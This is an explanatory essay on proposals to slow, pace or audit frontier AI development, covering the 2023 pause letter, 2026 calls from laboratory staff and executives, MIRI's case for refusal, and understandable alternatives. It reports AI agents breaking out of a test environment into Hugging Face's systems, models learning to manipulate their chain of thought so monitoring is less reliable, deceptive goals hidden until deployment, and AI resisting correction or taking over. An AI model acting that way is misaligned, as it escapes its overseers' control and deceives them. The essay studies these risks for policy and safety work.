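# Can slow, auditable AI development replace building powerful systems? How limits on scaling and self-improvement would work

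## What is being proposed when people ask for slower, auditable AI?

Calls for slower, auditable AI development concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since 2023 a growing number of people, lately including the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, have argued that the world may need to slow this work down. Their proposals range from a permanent ban on the most powerful systems to outside inspection of companies that otherwise build as fast as they like.

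As the term is used here, a company's work is auditable if an outsider has enough access to confirm or refute the company's claims about it. A published safety report alone is not enough, because readers have to trust the company's account of its tests.

### How companies make a frontier model

A developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in enormous amounts of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand, so the developer finds out what the model can do largely by testing it afterwards. This is one reason people complain that even the builders do not understand these systems.

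Pretraining takes months on thousands of specialised chips, and the usual measure of its size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. A developer can work this out before the run begins, so the figure appeals to anyone who wants to set a limit in advance. It is only a rough guide to what the finished model will be able to do.

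Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing software, and a person or an automatic grader scores the attempts. The algorithm then changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers rely on this stage to turn a text predictor into a system that can carry out long tasks with tools. Much of the work on alignment, which means getting a model's goals and behaviour to match what its developers intend, also happens here. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a mismatch may stay hidden until the system has more autonomy or capability.

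An AI company's staff often use a new model before any customer does. Running a trained model, for customers or staff, is called inference. It requires computing power, so a company has to divide its chips between training, experiments and inference. Outsiders see little of companies' internal use of their models, but much of the current worry is about it, because staff spend much of their time building the next model. AI systems already help them write software and analyse experiments, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* (2026). Using AI models to build better AI models is called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, each model builds its successor without human involvement.

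Release comes last. The company gives customers access to the model through a product or a programming interface, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. It cannot undo publishing the weights.

Each kind of limit in the debate takes hold at a different point in this sequence.

| Stage | Limit | What a company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Compute threshold | Get approval for any training run above a set amount of compute, or not start it at all |
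| Pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments | Research compute cap | Keep the work of making models more capable within a set share of its computing power |
| Internal use | Waiting period | Let a minimum time pass between finishing a model and using it to develop more capable ones |
| Release | Staged deployment | Widen the model's use step by step, each step depending on tests and safeguards |
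| Every stage | Embedded evaluators | Admit independent assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's |

A risk assessment or a safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) can come before any of these stages. Someone who checks a model just before release can test it directly, but by then the company may have been using it in-house for months, and a thief may have had the chance to steal the weights. A regulator who steps in before pretraining avoids both problems but has no model to test, and must rely on a plan, a compute figure and the record of earlier models.

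### The public calls, from 2023 to 2026

The best-known early call came in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, described a race to build minds that "no one — not even their creators — can understand, predict, or reliably control" (quoted in Murray, 2023). *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) soon stated that the institute did not want a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market.

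Two features of the letter have lasted. The first is its call for outside review and a limit on speed, though people remember the letter only for the word "pause". It quoted OpenAI, which had written that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of compute. The signatories replied that the point had come. The second is the lack of any explanation of how the pause would be verified, which Fortune (2023) pointed out. The letter said only that the pause should be "public and verifiable", and that governments should impose one if the companies would not agree.

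Three years later the demand came from inside the companies. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let the world slow AI development together. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

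Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to the Reuters report *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* (Rooprai, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. By early August there were 1,324 signatories, according to Simon Willison's weblog (2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), relayed a rough early count by company: 546 from Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (1.9%). The percentages are approximate because the staff totals came from LinkedIn, but they show that the signatories were a small minority of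 the workforce, though many of them were senior. SpaceX, which owns the laboratory xAI, was conspicuously missing.

Employees of rich companies need a government's help because a laboratory that slows alone falls behind its rivals and may not make the world any safer. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating, but each does worse by being the only one to cooperate. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but added that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

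In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slower pace now. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive anyone to a significant degree or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He believes that has changed, and that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment.

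In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would try a 14-day waiting period of its own. On the same day, OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

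### Five positions that people confuse

Calls for slower AI development are described in different terms, which stand for different policies. Axios described Anthropic's June 2026 publication as a call for a "pause" mechanism, and Rooprai wrote that the company wanted laboratories to consider a coordinated pause. Business Standard described the same position as an option to slow development temporarily. In a comment that thezvi reproduced, Anthropic referred to tools to "deliberately pace" the frontier.

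**Refusing to build** is the position that nobody should make AI systems beyond human understanding or control, however carefully they do it. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). The refusal applies to one kind of system, so a person can hold this view and still welcome a great deal of other AI.

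**Pausing** means stopping the development of more capable models, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. The 2023 letter combined the two. Its signatories asked for a pause of at least six months, and also wanted powerful systems to wait until people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Six months could easily pass without that confidence, and a pause that continued beyond then would be hard to tell from a refusal.

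**Pacing** means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given capability, without necessarily stopping work. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and third parties would confirm that they had done so. A temporary stop by one company can be a way of pacing. Anthropic, for example, moved the start of pretraining from November to January 2027 and continued smaller-scale research in the meantime, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026). The distinction between pacing and pausing matters more for an industry-wide rule, because a pause halts all progress at the frontier while a pacing rule only limits its speed.

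**Staged release** controls who may use a model that already exists. In the summer of 2026, Nolan reports, American officials had concerns about the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the company had to delay the full rollout and split it into restricted tiers. Staged release can keep dangerous abilities away from most users for a while, but the developer can still train the next model and use the restricted one in-house while doing so.

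**Auditing without a limit on speed** would let companies build as fast as they can, so long as outsiders can see what they are doing. Embedded evaluators on their own would be an example. They would check that a company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes, but they would not limit how fast it builds. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Auditing could also support a pause or a pacing rule, since somebody has to confirm that companies are obeying it. Amodei calls the evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace.

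People often hold several of these positions at once, or sign the same text while holding different ones. Among the OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Micah Carroll thought that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy said he was against stopping. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. The statement's breadth helped it gather signatures, but also makes it weak evidence of support for any particular limit.

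Amodei's own programme includes auditing, checks before release and pacing, but he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they can't. Those who would refuse to build it think the evidence already suggests that people can't do so safely, or that nobody should take the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism of the July statement is reprinted by thezvi, observed that if experts disagreed about a bridge as badly as they disagree about AI, the authorities would close it at once.

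Whether people will accept a refusal to build more powerful AI depends heavily on whether systems that people can understand could do the work companies want from the powerful ones, in medicine and science for instance. If they could, refusing would mean giving up far less than Amodei supposes. Otherwise, or if companies build the powerful systems anyway, the question becomes whether anyone can keep that development slow enough for outsiders to check.

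## Why refuse to build systems that people cannot understand?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the fullest case for refusal. MIRI is a nonprofit that has studied AI alignment for two decades. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a hostile critique, calls the book the nearest thing to a standard text. The book is about superintelligence, which MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific and military ones.

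The refusal is conditional. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes the book's central claim, which covers superintelligence built with methods like today's. MIRI expects that safer methods exist in principle but sees no realistic hope of them soon.

1. Training produces systems whose goals nobody specified, and nobody can read those goals off the finished system.
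2. Tests on weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones.
3. People could not correct a sufficiently capable system after it failed.
4. Therefore nobody should build such systems until people can understand them.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold all four. Some of the people building frontier models accept a good part of the first two.

### Goals, tests and correction

MIRI says a system has a goal if it keeps pushing the world towards a particular outcome, as the chess program Stockfish pushes towards a win whatever its opponent plays. The system need not have desires or feelings. Companies want this persistence because long tasks require it. But training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. MIRI compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, and one result was a human taste for sugar and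 fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) also describes AI as "grown more than designed". He compares research on its inner workings to neuroscience, in which people discover small mechanisms but cannot fully describe what the whole is doing. His example of values that carried over only in part is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

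Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in 2023, thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain, and the training algorithm uses this access directly. She argues that training will probably remove a secret plan that does nothing to improve the score. This is a fair reason to expect fewer hidden goals than MIRI does. But developers can read the numbers without knowing what they mean, and some bad habits do improve the score. Pachocki warns that if developers train a model with generally good patterns of thought hard enough on difficult objectives, it can learn to bend those thoughts to meet the objectives.

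The claim about tests rests on a distinction Yudkowsky and Soares draw between Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and After, when it would succeed if it tried. Developers have to do all their testing Before, but their methods have to work After. *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces an analogy from the book's online supplement, in which a colleague called Bob is tried out as the mock dictator of a town before he is given a country. While the townspeople can still throw him out, his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army.

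An alignment researcher in that discussion answers that there will be many Bobs, each doing real work and slightly more capable than the last. Developers would miss the danger only if the models hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher finds this very unlikely and expects increasingly large failures along the way. A defender of the book replies that people would fix the failures they saw, but still couldn't truly test the improved monitoring until an AI was able to take over.

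The comments on *The Problem* contain much the same dispute. One critic argues that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions matters only if it affects the thing you tested. Another quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try but thinks they can learn something about it from earlier failures. A defender asks readers to suppose that two dozen things change between Before and After. Researchers notice early signs of twelve and foresee six more, which leaves six surprises. If each surprise has an independent chance p of breaking the safety method, the method survives all six with probability (1 − p)⁶. That is about 94% if p is 1% and 53% if p is 10%. Nobody knows p or how many surprises there would be.

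What matters most, I think both sides would accept, is whether the AI is working against its overseers.

If a system behaves well only because misbehaviour would fail, it will stop behaving well once misbehaviour would succeed. Otherwise, its later failures should resemble its earlier ones. The objections do not refute the modest claim that test results may not predict later behaviour. However, MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% without a strong policy response, and that estimate requires the stronger claim that test results probably won't predict later behaviour. Neither discussion establishes this stronger claim.

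A capable system would treat correction as an obstacle, because it is less likely to achieve any goal if somebody switches it off or rewrites that goal. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* grants that a superintelligence with long-term plans and no particular wish for people to flourish could probably kill everyone, but faults the book for not defending its later assumptions. Lawfare lists the success of an AI takeover among the questions that the book leaves open. Today's systems can still be corrected, since OpenAI was able to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to prevent this. The abilities that a takeover would require, such as hacking and designing pathogens, may also arrive at different times.

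### Four things "understand" can mean

Suppose an AI model writes a mathematical proof a million lines long in a formal language. A proof checker, a small conventional program, confirms that every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, but no mathematician can follow the whole argument. Whether people "understand" what the model has done depends on what they mean by the word.

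| Sense of "understand" | What people can do | The machine-written proof |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the mechanism | Explain how the network's internal parts produced a result | Nobody can say how the model found the proof |
| Following the reasoning | Grasp the steps that lead to the result | People can read any single line but cannot see why the whole works |
| Predicting the behaviour | Know in advance what the system will do in new conditions | The proof is no guide to what the model will do next |
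| Checking the output | Confirm that a result is right, however the system reached it | The checker does this, if the formal statement matches what people meant |

There is no good reason to refuse such a proof. A sound checker rejects a false proof even when its author is trying to deceive, and a proof does nothing until somebody uses it. Most of the work companies want from powerful AI lacks these safeguards. No checker can confirm that a business strategy is wise or that the design of the next AI model is safe, and an agent with access to a computer network may act before anyone has reviewed its decisions.

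To identify a system's goals, people would have to trace its mechanism, or at least follow reasoning that faithfully reflects it. Developers have had some success with following the reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI monitors this text and tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

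To know whether test results will hold in new conditions, people have to predict how a system will behave there. Yudkowsky and Soares note that space probe engineers sometimes succeed on the first try in conditions they could never test, because they have strong predictive theories. Pachocki writes that AI researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise to new situations, and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI. But a partial prediction can be enough, just as anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat an amateur without predicting its every move. For safety, people need to be confident that a system will not do certain things in conditions nobody has tried.

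The claim about correction implies that checking protects people only while they can still throw away a bad result, before the system has done something irreversible.

The argument therefore supports a narrower rule than "never build what you cannot understand". The case for refusal is strongest against systems that could do irreversible harm and whose behaviour people cannot predict well enough to rule that harm out. Refusing every system whose mechanism people cannot trace would mean giving up models that companies released years ago. One participant in the discussion of the book suggested full human interpretability of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, as a condition for advancing the frontier, and nobody has met even that condition.

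### OpenAI's proposal for limits relative to people

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman have a different worry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, they write that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

They do not explain how this would happen, but a government might come to rely on a system whose advice is always good and whose reasons no official can follow. The officials would still sign the orders, but they would no longer have any basis for refusing. This could happen even if the system had no hidden goal, and better alignment would not restore the officials' ability to follow its reasoning and check its output.

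The post proposes "evolving limits" that could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety techniques grow. The test for passing the first capability threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the models. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman adds that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

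OpenAI also writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. This stated position is close to MIRI's condition, but MIRI wants governments to halt development now, while OpenAI considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI, up to a limit that nobody has set yet.

To set one, developers need a scale, and OpenAI's preferred candidate is perplexity, which it would use alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the measure depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

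L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^L

Here T is the number of tokens in the test text, and L is the log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published eight days before the post on control, Pachocki gives log-perplexities measured on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce what he considers groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the probability typically given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

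Pachocki wants developers to agree on a numerical limit that nobody will exceed until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The proposal does not define the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

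He admits four weaknesses in the measure. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It misses advances made after pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, which made models much more capable. The score also has a floor above zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody knows where that floor is, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability.

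Perplexity does not capture advances made after pretraining, which is a serious weakness. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2. Comparing models from different companies looks more tractable. Microsoft has already reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, using the same method of dividing text into tokens, and companies that divide text differently could report their scores per byte. The scale also has no reference point for human ability. A regulator could use perplexity to find out whether one model predicts text better than another, but OpenAI's principle concerns how far AI exceeds people.

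### Could developers learn to build these systems safely?

Amodei says the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds, and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. thezvi replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and does not explain how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong in time to stop.

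Amodei is surely right that developing AI carefully changes the odds of a good outcome. But his promise to stop if safe development proves impossible depends on warning signs appearing while developers can still stop. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that developers can count on such signs, so the promise will not reassure anyone who accepts their argument about Before and After.

Belrose's main argument against a pause was that people learn to make complex systems safe through feedback. They observe what a system does, choose a correction and try again. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have confined researchers to models that she thought were already fairly well aligned. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study and, in her view, achieved little through theory. She also warned that capability would jump when a pause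 ended, leaving developers less time to notice and correct mistakes. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows sixteenfold in ten years, and developers could use all of it at once.

OpenAI's experience partly supports Belrose. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress, and that monitoring a chain of thought became possible only because of advances in reasoning models. But a pause now would leave researchers with far stronger models than GPT-4, and with real failures to study. Belrose also assumed that each system would be only modestly more powerful than the last, and she thought almost all the catastrophic risk came from sudden jumps. OpenAI now considers a rapid series of advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027, and Pachocki doubts that alignment and monitoring could keep up. If he is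 right, people who want to learn from feedback have a reason to slow down, though not to stop permanently.

Refusal also means losing, or at least delaying, the benefits of more powerful systems. Amodei hopes for advances against major diseases and poverty. A delayed cure would come too late for people who die of the disease in the meantime. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence against dangerous AI that others build. That argument is much weaker if everyone refuses together, although attackers would keep the models they already have.

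### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, defends restraint without asking for a permanent refusal. In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he notes that safety research takes time. He argues that if humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, anyone who rules out slowing down is planning to die in those scenarios. He therefore wants governments and companies to start building the capacity to slow AI development, so that they can use it if the evidence of danger becomes stronger.

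He also questions the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, because a country doesn't necessarily gain by rushing when its rival holds back. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Your country has reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

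If a country values extinction at 0 and a surviving world that it leads at 1, rushing alone has an expected value of 0.5. Holding back together has an expected value of 0.9 × s, where s is the value of a surviving world in which neither country rushed. Holding back together is therefore better than rushing alone whenever s is above about 0.56. In that case, both countries rushing and both holding back are stable outcomes, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Carlsmith concedes that this reasoning fails if one government does not believe in the danger, because it will rush regardless.

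He concedes that restraint has considerable drawbacks. It delays the benefits of safe superintelligence for people alive today. International restraint tends to concentrate power over AI in few hands, and could give authoritarian governments an advantage. A badly run effort could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer, or let unused technical progress build up and then arrive all at once. He accepts that these drawbacks could one day outweigh the benefits of the available forms of restraint, even if a significant risk from misaligned AI remains.

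Carlsmith disagrees with campaigners who would almost entirely abandon technical safety research in favour of restraint. A total shutdown could also block the alignment research it was meant to allow time for. Anyone who wants to refuse to build powerful systems until people understand them has to decide which experiments can continue, and some of the most useful ones may need models close to those they want to prevent.

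## Could AI built to be understood do the work of more powerful systems?

Researchers have proposed several kinds of understandable AI that might replace more powerful systems. Any of them looks adequate on a task chosen to suit it. A pocket calculator, for example, is easy to audit and is better at long division than any mathematician. A fairer test of a substitute has three parts.

1. Tasks: the substitute does the work that people wanted from the powerful system.
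2. Cost: developers and users can bear the extra money, computing power and delay.
3. Competition: people still choose the substitute when a rival offers them the opaque system.

If AI built to be understood can do the work of more powerful systems and only competition from them holds it back, governments can help by restricting those systems. There is little governments can do if it isn't capable of the work.

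### Systems made from understandable parts

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, is the most literal attempt at understandable AI. Conjecture wants systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". These systems would reproduce the steps of human reasoning, but not the neurons of a brain. Developers would break a job into steps that a person could carry out, and use an opaque neural network only where nothing simpler works. Conjecture calls computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic", and developers would track every place where a system relies on it.

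On its website, Conjecture describes automating real workflows with components trained for specific tasks, using language models sparingly. Insurance claims might suit this approach. A language model could extract the date and the damage from a customer's letter, and ordinary code could then apply the policy's terms. An auditor who doubted the result could check the extracted facts against the letter and run the code again.

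Conjecture hopes that developers who understand a system's parts will know in advance what it cannot do, and can keep it within roughly human abilities. People have long experience of managing other people, so the company expects ordinary laws to work on systems with similar limits. One reader replied that people clearly don't know how to make powerful companies, including AI companies, behave safely.

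The proposal does reasonably well on tasks that experts can explain, but much human skill is hard to explain. Conjecture concedes that a lot of human intuition counts as Magic too, so a system that copies a doctor's sense that something is wrong may need the kind of network its developers wanted to avoid. The company also admits that its approach is slower, and compares it to the chess program Deep Blue, which took a lot of custom human work and was far weaker than the later AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. The comparison suggests that Conjecture's systems could also lose to more powerful competitors. A commenter on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* added that the work was disconnected from everyone else's and would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful.

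*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead divides AI by task, in a model called comprehensive AI services. A service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time, according to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*. Translating a contract is a service, but making a company as rich as possible is not, because that job has no natural end. To create a service, researchers choose a problem, define a space of possible solutions, write down an objective and use an optimisation method to search for a system that meets it, according to the Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)*.

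In Drexler's model, a large enough collection of services could do almost any task. The model also allows for agents, which he describes as "a class of service-providing products" (quoted in Pablo, 2022). But a bounded service can still be opaque. Shah (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, also points out that AI research would itself become an automated service, leading to recursive improvement. AI could therefore advance just as fast in a world of services as in the one that worried the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*.

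Since Drexler's report, developers have turned to foundation models, which they train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the report for neglecting these models. Adapting one large model is usually cheaper than training a hundred small ones. The same network may translate contracts, write software and answer questions about chemistry, while the instructions and code around it limit what each service does. Drexler's own update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, takes large language models into account and treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. That may describe well how companies sell AI today, but customers of a narrow service can no longer assume that it runs on a narrow model.

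### Systems that predict, and systems with proofs

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of modern AI, wants to build AI that is intelligent but has no agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" made up of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They want it to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help people build smarter AI more safely. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it.

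*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later made the design much more specific, starting with the training data. Suppose a manufacturer's website says that a drug is safe. A chatbot trained on that sentence learns to produce similar ones. LawZero would first rewrite the sentence as a record that the manufacturer made the claim on a certain date. Whether the drug is safe would be a separate unknown, which the predictor would have to estimate from the claim, trial results, injury reports and everything else in the data.

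Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. This property rules out reinforcement learning based on users' approval. If the larger system has to act, separate, auditable code handles the action. That code uses the predictor to estimate how likely an output is to cause harm, and withholds the output if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

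The safety argument ends in a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Before training, developers could in principle sort all possible predictors into bands by their scores on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most R times C. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, that bound would be 0.1%. If C were a million, it would be 100%, which is uninformative. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that are consistent with one another. They expect C to be small because training doesn't directly reward such a pattern. Neither number is known for a real system, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts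 but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

The step that rewrites the data so far has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. The claims about accuracy hold only in the limit of ample data and computing power. The argument also leaves out misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Honest mistakes are a large omission. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction alone does not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

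LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, so nobody can yet compare a Scientist AI with a frontier model on real tasks. A Scientist AI seems able to forecast and design experiments, but not to repair software over several days unless somebody adds the agent that the safety argument leaves out. Even using it only to check other systems would be expensive. Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the checker must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors and would need training at the scale of frontier models. LawZero started with about $30 million, and LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia in July.

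Bengio acknowledges in Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) that most leading laboratories, under pressure to make quick profits and reduce costs, still prefer autonomous agents. He can avoid this problem by selling the Scientist AI as a guardrail, since customers would keep their agents. But the guardrail would then work alongside a powerful opaque system, not replace it.

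David Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a proof rather than an honest forecast. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

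Imagine an AI controller for a chemical reactor that must stay below 200°C. The world model assumes that the reaction heats the contents by at most 3 degrees a minute. The controller reads the temperature every five minutes, stops the reaction at any reading of 180 degrees or more, and needs one minute to do so. In the worst case the reading is just under 180, and the temperature goes on rising for six minutes:

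180 + 6 × 3 = 198

The verifier can confirm this limit without analyzing how the controller's neural network works, because it only has to check that the network always obeys the shutdown rule. But if the real reaction can heat up by 4 degrees a minute, the temperature could reach 204 degrees even though the proof is valid, because the proof relies on a world model that assumes slower heating. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to overestimate the dangers where possible.

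This would be an excellent substitute wherever engineers can specify both how the physical system behaves and what counts as harm. Few of the jobs that companies market AI agents for meet those conditions. Nobody has a world model of a company's customers, or a specification of good legal advice, that would support a proof. Researchers hope to have AI systems learn verifiable world models for themselves. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites progress on measuring how far such a model departs from the environment it describes, but still presents the whole approach as a vision.

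### Refusing only one combination of abilities

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would let companies build most kinds of AI in the usual opaque way. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps with little human oversight, as a self-driving car does. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones its developers did not train it for, and strong intelligence if it performs like a human expert at what it does best. GPT-4 was strong only in generality, while AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence.

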